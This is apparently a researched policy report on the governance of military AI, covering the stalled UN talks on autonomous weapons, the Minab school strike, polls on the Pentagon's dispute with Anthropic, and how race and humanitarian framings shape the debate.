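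The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. They cover all military AI, including decision support, so in principle they are the talks best suited to frontier models. Their declarations are voluntary, and support has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, Reuters reported. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

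In December 2024, the General Assembly also passed a separate resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. So governments discuss decision support, but only in forums whose results are not binding.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Ahead of the November conference, the group of experts in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September after three years of work, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

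On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Their plan, led by Ireland, would have given negotiators 25 days over three sessions in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final talks were private, so his account may favour his own side.

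A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. A compromise on Friday proposed a "framework protocol", but few delegates seemed to know what that meant. Overnight, the majority gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, under the draft, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Guterres had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

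Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. the phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". The talks ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

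The optimistic view has some merit, because the earlier mandate covered only elements of a possible instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But any party can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028, and more drones will be in service by then.

### Where the main states stand

| State or group | General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons | Position on binding rules |
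|---|---|---|
| United States | For in 2024, against in 2025 | Prefers voluntary norms and controls that each state sets for itself |
| Russia | Against in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Says existing law is enough |
| China | Abstained in 2023 and 2024 | Supports a ban in principle, but on a very narrow class of weapons |
| India | Against in 2023, abstained in 2024 | Considers a treaty premature |
| Israel | Abstained in 2023 and 2024 | Opposed a timetable for a binding instrument |
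| United Kingdom | For in 2024 | Did not join the October call, and has relied on existing law |
| France, Germany, Italy | For in 2024 | Joined the October call for a negotiating mandate |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | For in 2024 | Proposed immediate treaty negotiations |

China's position is further from the campaigners' than it sounds. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" weapons as ones that, among other things, cannot be stopped once launched and kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict China.

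European governments are divided, and accounts of their behaviour conflict. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of Guardian reporting, lists France and Germany among the states that resisted being bound, although both had signed the October call. They may want negotiations without wanting every proposed rule, but the summary gives no details.

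Distance from Russia also seems to matter. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states among the states that abstained in 2024. Ukraine relies on drones to make up for having fewer soldiers, and its neighbours expect they might have to do the same.

Much of the pressure for a treaty comes from the Global South. The ICRC noted that 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called in February 2023 for urgent negotiations on bans and regulations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* records that 14 governments, including Colombia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, submitted a complete draft protocol the same year. Most of these countries are unlikely to build autonomous weapons soon but could face them, so they have a strong interest in a ban and little to lose from it. Countries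 in the Global South do not all agree, however. Pakistan pressed the conference to act, while India, which has its own weapons programmes, has been much more reluctant.

Estimates of how many states support a binding instrument vary with the question asked. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC counted more than 70 that wanted to start negotiations.

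### Should willing states go ahead alone?

Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty must now look outside the convention. Governments frustrated by the consensus rule have done so before, when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but many other states destroyed their stockpiles, and the trade in mines shrank.

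The opposing case is that a treaty without the main developers would mostly restrain states that weren't going to build the weapons anyway. Recent experience with the mine ban supports this, and suggests that states may not stay in a treaty if they believe the banned weapon could decide their survival and their likely enemy never accepted the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the mine ban treaty in 2025 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it.

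The consensus route has so far produced no binding limits. A treaty negotiated outside it could at least settle definitions and make suppliers in member countries more cautious. It would have little direct effect on American frontier models unless the United States joined, though a member state might refuse to let its own forces use them in certain weapons.

### Why a treaty on weapons misses a model that recommends

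The experts' draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). The combination must do all three to qualify. A model that studies images and proposes a building to strike has identified a target and arguably selected it. But if an officer approves the strike and a pilot carries it out, the combination is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer contributed little to the decision.

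The wording changed slightly in September. The December draft required a "functionally integrated" combination, while the final report refers to components "operating together". The second version more easily covers a general-purpose model that sends targets to a drone by radio from a data centre. The report also allows for indirect control, through steps people take before an attack. Careful planning could therefore count as control even if nobody looked at the individual target, much as it could under the Pentagon's directive.

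Diplomats chose this boundary because a definition of "autonomous weapon" that included every program that influenced a strike would cover maps, radar displays and weather forecasts. Compliance would also be hard to verify. An inspector can examine a gun turret, but the model that drafts a target list may also be used for routine office work, such as formatting slides.

An AI agent makes the boundary harder to apply. It might search several databases, compile a file on a possible target, work out which aircraft is closest, and give an officer a finished order to approve. The officer legally makes the decision, but the agent has already selected which facts and targets the officer sees. An officer with two minutes to decide and another forty files waiting may approve the order only because nothing looks obviously wrong.

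American and Russian diplomats argue that existing law is enough. Their argument is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because with decision support a person has a duty to verify the target and can be held responsible. But the law requires "feasible" precautions without stating how many minutes, images or second opinions are enough, and armies have always disagreed about this. The disagreement matters more when a system can propose hundreds of targets a day, because checking them is now the slowest part of the process.

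### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International said the strike killed 156 people, including 120 children, and called it an unlawful American attack. Human Rights Watch said investigators should treat it as a possible war crime.

Trump at first blamed Iran, while Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found US forces responsible. Officials told the newspaper that the target was a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, and that the planners had used out-of-date intelligence that still showed the school building as part of the base.

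It is not publicly known whether AI helped choose the target. US forces used Maven, and reportedly Claude, for targeting in the same campaign, so a target on the first day could well have passed through this software. Even if it did, that would not prove that a model picked the school, or that a person working without one would have caught the mistake.

Amodei, who did not know whether Claude had been involved, told Bloomberg in June that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. The company's ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover a strike that an officer approved. The red line over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon business therefore has nearly the same limit as the definition that diplomats spent years negotiating, and the Minab strike probably falls outside both.

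If the preliminary finding is right, the failure was one of precaution, because someone should have noticed that the record was old and checked the building again. A model could have made that failure more likely by copying the old label into a target file that looked freshly checked, or prevented it by comparing the record with recent images and flagging a playground. A ban on decision support would rule out both uses. A narrower rule might require every target record to show when someone last verified it, and a person to look at a recent image before approving a strike on any building near civilians. No forum is close to making such a rule binding.

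Amnesty could be right that the strike was unlawful even if everyone involved believed they were attacking a base, because the duty to verify targets does not depend on intent. A war crime would require more, such as proof that someone knew about the school or, on a broader interpretation, recklessly ignored the signs. Establishing whether the strike was a war crime requires an investigation, which Human Rights Watch asked for. Investigators would want the target file, the record of who approved it, and the logs of any model that contributed. When a model runs on a classified network, its supplier does not have those logs, so only the armed forces under investigation can produce them.

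## What does the public think about military AI?

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite public opinion, partly because the law of war invokes the "dictates of public conscience". Surveys support them on one point, since most people want a human to decide when to kill, but support for other military uses of AI is much wider. In the United States, more people sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon, though Republicans leaned the other way. All these results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The evidence that public anger changed one company's contract is also stronger than the evidence that it changed any government's policy.

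### Six uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The paper dates the survey to January 2026, but its appendix shows that the polling firm Ipsos collected answers from 28 January to 2 March. Most people therefore probably answered before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic peaked and before the war with Iran.

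Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not. Within each group, the uses ranged from software that only analyses to a system that acts by itself. These are the average ratings in five of the countries:

| Use of AI | Lethal? | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
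| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 | 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.52 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 | 5.41 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
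| Destroy enemy units with no human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 | 4.98 |

Respondents in all nine countries rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. Americans rated software that identifies targets almost as highly as drones that jam radios, and ratings fell sharply only when no human was involved. Anthropic and the diplomats in Geneva set their limits at roughly the same point.

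Jungherr and colleagues report that every average is above the midpoint of the scale, which they give as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The British rating of the autonomous lethal system is just below 4, and the other averages lean towards approval. The 3.5 is probably a slip, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the British figure as below the midpoint.

Missing answers are a bigger problem because the averages in the table leave out people who chose "cannot assess" and rated none of the six uses. Their share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. They were more likely to be women, older or less educated, and they tended to see fewer benefits in AI and object more strongly to machines that kill. The averages therefore probably overstate how comfortable the public is with military AI, especially in Europe.

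The study's national averages are only roughly comparable, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

### Who supports military AI

The study averaged each respondent's six ratings into one index of support for military AI and compared it with the person's other views. The strongest link was with belief in AI's benefits to society. Respondents who rated those benefits one point higher on a seven-point scale were on average 0.45 points more supportive of military AI, with the model's other variables held constant. The questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity's existence, and none mentioned war.

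Hawkishness, meaning a readiness to accept military force, came second. One more point of it went with 0.17 of a point more support.

Moral opposition to killing by machine had almost no link with the overall index (b = -0.01). Five of the six uses do not involve a machine killing by itself, which makes this less surprising. The link was clear for the autonomous lethal system alone: people whose moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger (roughly 1.3 points) rated it about 0.17 points lower. Belief in AI's benefits still had a link about four times as strong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern when they analysed the lethal and non-lethal uses separately.

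Two features of the survey may have weakened the link. First, the question described an "AI-controlled defence system", and people may forgive more in a system that protects soldiers than in a drone that attacks them. Jungherr and colleagues expect that asking about an offensive weapon would have produced a stronger link. Second, nearly everyone endorsed the moral principle, so it does little to distinguish between respondents. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control. Yet they gave 4.31 to a system that makes such decisions without human control, so many people seem willing to make an exception when they find it useful.

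Support for military AI rose with perceived risk, by 0.10 of a point for each extra point of risk, although the researchers had expected people who fear AI to oppose its military use. They suggest that some people may reason strategically that if AI is dangerous and rivals will have it, their own country needs it too. Others may think AI is powerful, and so give high scores to both its dangers and its uses.

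Another explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. In Taiwan, respondents on average agreed both that military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). A habit of agreeing would create small positive links between answers to unrelated questions. It might also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, another unexpected result. The link with perceived benefits is probably too strong to come from this habit alone.

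The study measured people's attitudes only once, so it cannot show that one attitude causes another. Trust in technology or in government might make people both optimistic about AI and relaxed about its military use. The paper suggests that everyday experience of AI, even of "smart toasters", may matter more than fears of killer robots. This goes beyond the data, because the model included beliefs about AI's effects on society but no measure of people's experience with it.

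If the link with perceived benefits is causal, support in the United States may be falling. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. By the end of September, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to the headline of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Judging by the nine-country survey, though, such fear need not turn people against military AI.

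### Americans on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most Americans had barely followed the dispute when pollsters first asked about it. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing. Pollsters therefore had to explain the dispute before asking who was right, and their explanation could influence the answers.

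Even so, the public leaned towards the company in each of the main polls. In early March, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools or whether the military should be able to use them any way it wants. A few days later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described both positions and asked voters whether they were closer to Anthropic or to Hegseth.

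| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Company's side – military's side | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | 53% – 29% | 58% for the company | 43% for the company |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Adults | 44% – 25% | 64% – 10% | 24% – 47% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | 47% – 31% | 78% – 4% | 14% – 62% |

Republican support for the company's side falls sharply from the top of the table to the bottom. Morning Consult's question gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might forbid, and these are the limits Republicans find easiest to accept. Change Research's question named Hegseth, which gave Republicans a cue to back their own side. Wording cannot explain the whole fall, since the samples differ and Trump publicly attacked Anthropic between the first poll and the second. Voters from military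 families preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

The parties were much closer on human control of lethal force. In Morning Consult's February poll, 81% of both Democrats and Republicans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of it. A Republican could want that rule and still think that a software company should not impose it. One man told Change Research that a company doing so was like a fork maker "saying you aren't allowed to use them right handed".

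People who expect AI to be good for society were also more willing to trust the military with it. In the YouGov poll, they favoured letting the military use the tools as it likes by 45% to 40%, while those who expect AI to do harm backed the companies by 52% to 18%. This fits the main result of the nine-country survey.

Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for the advocacy group ARI (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). It asked what the government should do if a company refuses to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The most common answer, at 41%, was to "negotiate limits or safeguards". Another 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% would require it to allow those uses, and 31% were unsure.

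The list left out the most obvious response, buying from another supplier. Some of the people who chose negotiation might have preferred that, so the 41% is weak evidence that the public wanted the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms.

### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence on how wording affects answers comes from polls in which the same people answer two versions of a question. In March, the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) published a poll of 1,251 likely voters on whether the government should be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology. When the purpose was military operations, 53% said no, compared with 66% when it was analysing Americans' personal data.

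In its poll, ARI asked the same people several questions about autonomous weapons. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be free to kill in war without a final decision by a human, 57% said no and 29% said yes. When asked whether to require a human operator to approve lethal force first, 72% were in favour and 13% against. The two questions describe nearly the same rule, but the second presents it as a safeguard, which is easy to support.

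Americans' views on autonomous weapons can depend on whether other countries develop them first. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked what the US should do if other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. The survey covered 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Since several countries are already working on such weapons, the second question may be closer to the choice governments think they face.

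Comparing different polls is riskier, but some gaps are too wide to ignore:

- **Surveillance.** Quinnipiac asked in March about "the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes", and 45% were in favour and 44% against. ARI asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", and 62% said no. The first question supplies a good reason for surveillance, and the second supplies the victims.
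- **Targeting.** Quinnipiac's question was "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" It found 36% in favour and 51% against, with Republicans in favour by 56% to 27% and Democrats against by 72% to 20%. Yet Americans in the nine-country survey gave a fairly warm 4.85 out of 7 to AI that identifies "potential targets". "Select" suggests that the machine decides, while "identify" leaves room for an officer. The Quinnipiac poll also came three weeks after the Minab school strike, so the news may have mattered as much as the verb.
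- **Punishment.** In Morning Consult's February poll, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary. But Robbins (2026), writing for the marketing agency Team Lewis, reports a March survey of 1,000 Americans in which 48% approved of labelling the company a supply chain risk and 24% disapproved. Someone who knows little about the case may take that label for an expert finding about unsafe software.

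Some poll questions leave little room for a neutral answer. Before asking people what they thought about AI in war, Slingshot Strategies' May *Focus Poll* (2026) told them that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had "blacklisted" it and signed with OpenAI. This introduction presented one side as good and the other as bad.

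Poll results depend on who is asked as well as how the question is worded. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a firm that supplies survey samples, asked people recruited through several commercial online panels whether they supported AI firms working with the government on defence. Overall, 31% did, 32% did not and 37% were neutral. But support was 42% in one panel and 22% in another, a gap about as wide as many of the differences that pollsters report as findings.

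### Why people oppose autonomous weapons

Researchers were debating public opinion on autonomous weapons long before frontier models. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans, including military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz repeated the question but asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Opposition fell, and Horowitz concluded that people's views depended on context. Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that Horowitz had primed people to approve. Horowitz (2016) replied on the same site, calling Carpenter's survey "path-breaking" but defending the value of further experiments.

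Both kinds of question are useful. A question without context records people's first reaction, while one with conditions shows what they would accept if the conditions were true. Much of the dispute among experts is about whether autonomous weapons would in fact protect troops or work better.

*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) explains why some people change their answers about autonomous weapons and others do not. It distinguishes four types of reasoning, based on whether a person's view is a moral conviction and whether it concerns what the weapon is or what it does. Horowitz and Maxey tested these types in two large American election surveys. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on the weapons' results, especially how well they would protect civilians.

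Moral conviction can therefore lead people to oppose these weapons or to support them. One person may believe that a machine must never choose to kill, whatever the tests show. Another, who believes just as strongly that armies must spare civilians, would oppose an inaccurate weapon but might come to demand an accurate one. Jungherr and colleagues measured only the first kind of moral opposition, so their survey provides little evidence about people who would change their minds if the weapons proved safer.

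Other experiments also suggest that many people are open to evidence. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study with a large American sample, found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. But American experiments may overstate approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, an experiment in several countries, points out that earlier studies often described the targets as "terrorists", whom few respondents want to protect.

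None of the American polls on the dispute gave respondents a figure for how often a military AI model makes mistakes, because no such figure is public. Respondents who wanted to judge the weapons by their results had to guess how reliable they were.

### Has public opinion constrained anyone?

There is little sign that voters have forced a change, though in principle they could. Requiring a human decision before any killing has almost 80% support, with no partisan divide, yet the Pentagon's directive still does not require a person to approve each target. Carpenter's survey already found opposition more than a decade ago.

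Military AI does not seem to have been a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), which began days after the vote, the war in Iran and relations with Israel were prominent issues in the campaigns. The institute's overview of the results does not mention AI.

The elections may still affect policy. Democrats won control of Congress, according to a post-election YouGov (2026) questionnaire, and Democratic senators wrote most of the 2026 proposals to limit military AI. If the new majority passes some of them, it will be acting on views that most of its voters share, even though those voters probably chose it for other reasons. The Republican-led Senate committee that adopted rules on autonomous weapons in June also acted in line with public opinion. But nobody has shown that its members were responding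 to polls, and Jack Reed's influence on the committee is enough to explain why it adopted the rules.

Recruitment may also be a constraint, because young people are the most hostile to military AI. In the March Quinnipiac poll, Americans born between 1997 and 2008 opposed the use of AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group supported it by 47% to 32%. AI companies will hire many of their next engineers from that younger generation. But engineers are not typical of their age group, and the earlier surveys of AI professionals found less hostility to Pentagon work. Google lost only a few people over its classified contract. The armed forces have their own recruitment worry, because the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military has fallen to the lowest level the Reagan Institute has recorded, though its overview does not connect that fall with AI.

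Customers have had the clearest effect. In the week after OpenAI signed its classified agreement, Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI obtained its extra limits on surveillance within days of signing. Its staff were also protesting, but the speed of the change suggests public anger mattered.

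Customers also had some financial power. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth roughly 1% of its annual revenue, Fortune (2026) reported, and some of its investors welcomed the goodwill its refusal had earned. A company that depends on civilian sales has good reason to fear a boycott more than the loss of one defence contract, unless the government also threatens its other business.

A boycott can work without majority support if enough customers care. But the March boycott did not undo OpenAI's agreement, and Google signed its own about eight weeks later with weaker protections. Boycotts also work only on companies that the public buys from, and Palantir and Anduril sell mainly to governments and other organisations.

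## How does the framing of the question favour some arguments?

Pollsters can shift an answer by rewording a question, and people who argue about policy try to do something similar when they choose how to describe an issue. When an official calls military AI a race with China, delay looks dangerous, but a humanitarian lawyer can make haste look dangerous by calling the same software a risk to civilians. It is hard to show that a description ever changed a decision. Few experiments have tried, and in the most direct one, a message about staying ahead of China changed almost nobody's opinion.

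### When a description changes a decision

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the best-known account of framing in a 1993 article. He wrote that people frame an issue when they select some parts of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. They can do this without saying anything false. For example, one accurate report on the Minab school strike could start with the out-of-date record, and another with whoever approved the target. Readers of the first would probably think about better databases, and readers of the second about a trial.

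Framing does not always work. A frame has to connect with something the audience already believes, so a warning about China does little to someone who doesn't see China as a rival. The audience also has to trust the source. In a 2001 experiment, the political scientist James Druckman found that an article's framing of a Ku Klux Klan rally shifted readers' views when they thought it came from The New York Times, but not when they thought it came from the National Enquirer, a tabloid. People who hear two strong, opposing frames often fall back on the values they already held.

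That last condition matters for a new technology because no description of it is widely accepted yet. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the sociologists' term "framing contests" for such periods, when professionals, users and journalists each promote the frame they favour. A frame that persuades the public still affects policy only if a decision-maker shares the public's view or has to respect it.

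The theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), makes a stronger claim about one kind of frame. A leader presents something as a threat to survival, usually the state's, and asks to set aside the normal rules to deal with it. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the threat and tolerates measures it would otherwise have resisted. Success is more likely if the story has a point of no return and a way out, if the speaker has authority on security, and if the danger looks threatening, as tanks near a border do.

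The effect of a framing depends heavily on its audience. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of American officials who present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. For this framing to work, European companies, voters and governments would have to accept it, and those with good experience of the products may not.

In January 2026, Hegseth set up a board that can waive any requirement not in statute. This was easier than blacklisting an American company because the officials who had to go along with it worked for him. The blacklisting had to survive in court, where one set of judges saw punishment for speech and another saw a supply risk. So a leader can securitise an issue without persuading the public, as long as the measure needs only the consent of people who already agree.

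### One targeting system, six descriptions

Suppose a language model reads drone reports, intercepted messages and old intelligence files, and ranks sixty buildings in a foreign city as possible targets. An officer spends three minutes reviewing each building and approves forty.

An official who believes there is a race with China will compare those three hours with the time a Chinese headquarters would need, and will see every check as a delay. The official will ask for a newer model and fewer approvals, and will want advice from people who know how fast China is moving.

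A campaigner against killer robots will notice how little the officer adds and ask when the army will remove the officer altogether. Campaigners usually propose a rule that a person must approve each attack, but that rule would change nothing here because a person already approves each one.

Lawyers for the government and the supplier will argue about whether the supplier may forbid this use. The military will use this model to strike forty buildings if the government wins, and may well use another company's model to do the same if the supplier wins.

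An engineer will want to know how many of the sixty buildings the model has identified correctly. If realistic tests show that it gets 57 right, and the army has decided that three mistakes in sixty are acceptable, the engineer has no further objection. This answer does not address the objection of someone who thinks the bombing is wrong.

A humanitarian lawyer will ask what stands next to each building and when someone last checked. The lawyer will want a recent photograph, more than three minutes, and an inquiry if a strike goes wrong. A soldier under rocket fire from one of those buildings might reasonably object that nobody has accounted for the harm caused by waiting.

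A civil-liberties lawyer will see that the model could rank people in Ohio by the same method, combining their messages, movements and records. The remedies for that are warrants and limits on buying data. These would do little for people in the foreign city, because the US Constitution mostly does not protect them.

| Frame | What the problem is | Whose expertise counts | Remedy | Whose concern drops out |
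|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with China | The military adopts AI too slowly | Analysts of China, AI developers | Newer models, fewer approvals | People harmed by an untested system |
| Killer robots | Machines are taking over the decision to kill | Disarmament lawyers, roboticists, ethicists | A ban, or compulsory human approval | Victims of strikes that a person approved in haste |
| Government against supplier | The wrong party sets the limits | Contract and constitutional lawyers | An "any lawful use" clause, or protection for suppliers | Everyone outside the contract |
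| Reliability | Nobody knows the error rate | Engineers, testers | Realistic tests and a maximum failure rate | People who object to the work itself |
| Danger to civilians | Forces hit the wrong building, or cause excessive harm | Humanitarian lawyers, investigators, witnesses | Fresh checks, more time, inquiries | People whom a faster strike would protect |
| Domestic rights | The state could profile its own residents | Surveillance and privacy lawyers | Warrants, limits on buying and using data | Foreigners |

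All six descriptions can be true of the same system, but the remedies conflict. The engineer's tests take months that the official thinks the country does not have. If the model passes those tests, the army may let it propose six hundred buildings, leaving the officer even less time for the check that the humanitarian lawyer wanted.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how one framing can displace another. Anthropic first defended one of its two exceptions on grounds of reliability and the other on grounds of domestic rights. After Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over operations, and Anthropic sued, most of the argument was about which of them could decide how the military used the model, and neither court had to consider how often a model proposes the wrong target.

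Ordinary people may use none of these frames. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether people think of military AI mainly as a moral problem, as a question of military power, or as one more kind of AI, like chatbots and recommender systems. They found that attitudes to military AI were strongly linked to belief in AI's general benefits, which fits the last of these best. If so, campaigners and generals may both be addressing people whose views on military AI come from what they think of everyday AI.

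### How companies and politicians talk about a race

Critics objected to race language well before armies used frontier models. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing. Developers who think they are in a race may cut corners on safety, and governments that think so become less willing to cooperate. An actual race would add other dangers, including conflict. They were warning of possible harms and did not measure whether any had occurred.

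*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction, which almost nobody outside the West promotes in its strong form. The critic argues that the real race is among companies headquartered in the United States.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest study of what those companies say. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, read the submissions that AI companies sent the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan, along with speeches and hearings. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a global competition whose outcome "policy decisions will determine". Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance. Amazon used milder language and mentioned open markets.

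The companies attached requests to these warnings. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI argued that state rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win.

Abiri selected telling quotations and did not count anything, so it is hard to know how typical the quotations are. A content analysis would apply the same coding rules to every submission, including those from universities and campaign groups, and report how often each frame appeared and which requests came with it.

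The dates also make it doubtful that the submissions persuaded the White House of anything. Trump had already signed an order on 23 January 2025 that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Seven weeks later, Google welcomed that goal in the same words in its submission. By repeating the president's phrase, Google was trying to please him rather than change his mind.

People who describe AI development as a race take for granted that the country must stay ahead, but they can still disagree about how. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to build the capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Abiri notes that Democrats in Congress have accepted the idea of a contest with China and argued that well-designed rules would help America win it.

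The argument that the US is in an AI race also fails sometimes. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senators had heard the argument for months, and many agreed that there was a race, but they did not accept that it required giving up state AI laws.

Chinese officials use some of the same language, which suggests that the race narrative is not purely Western. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony". That July, Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. Abiri reads this as a Chinese version of the same sacrifice, but the final rules kept security assessments and strict content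 controls, so Beijing gave up fairly little. Outsiders have to infer the motive because the Chinese government does not publish its internal debates.

In a larger study of language, Anthis and colleagues used computers to analyse millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three recurring debates, over how developers build AI, whether an AI system is more like a tool or a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. Talk of an AI race belongs to the third debate, but the study covers AI in general rather than defence. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race, which most earlier critics had overlooked. Neither study counts how often defence officials use each frame or compares those counts with what the officials then decided.

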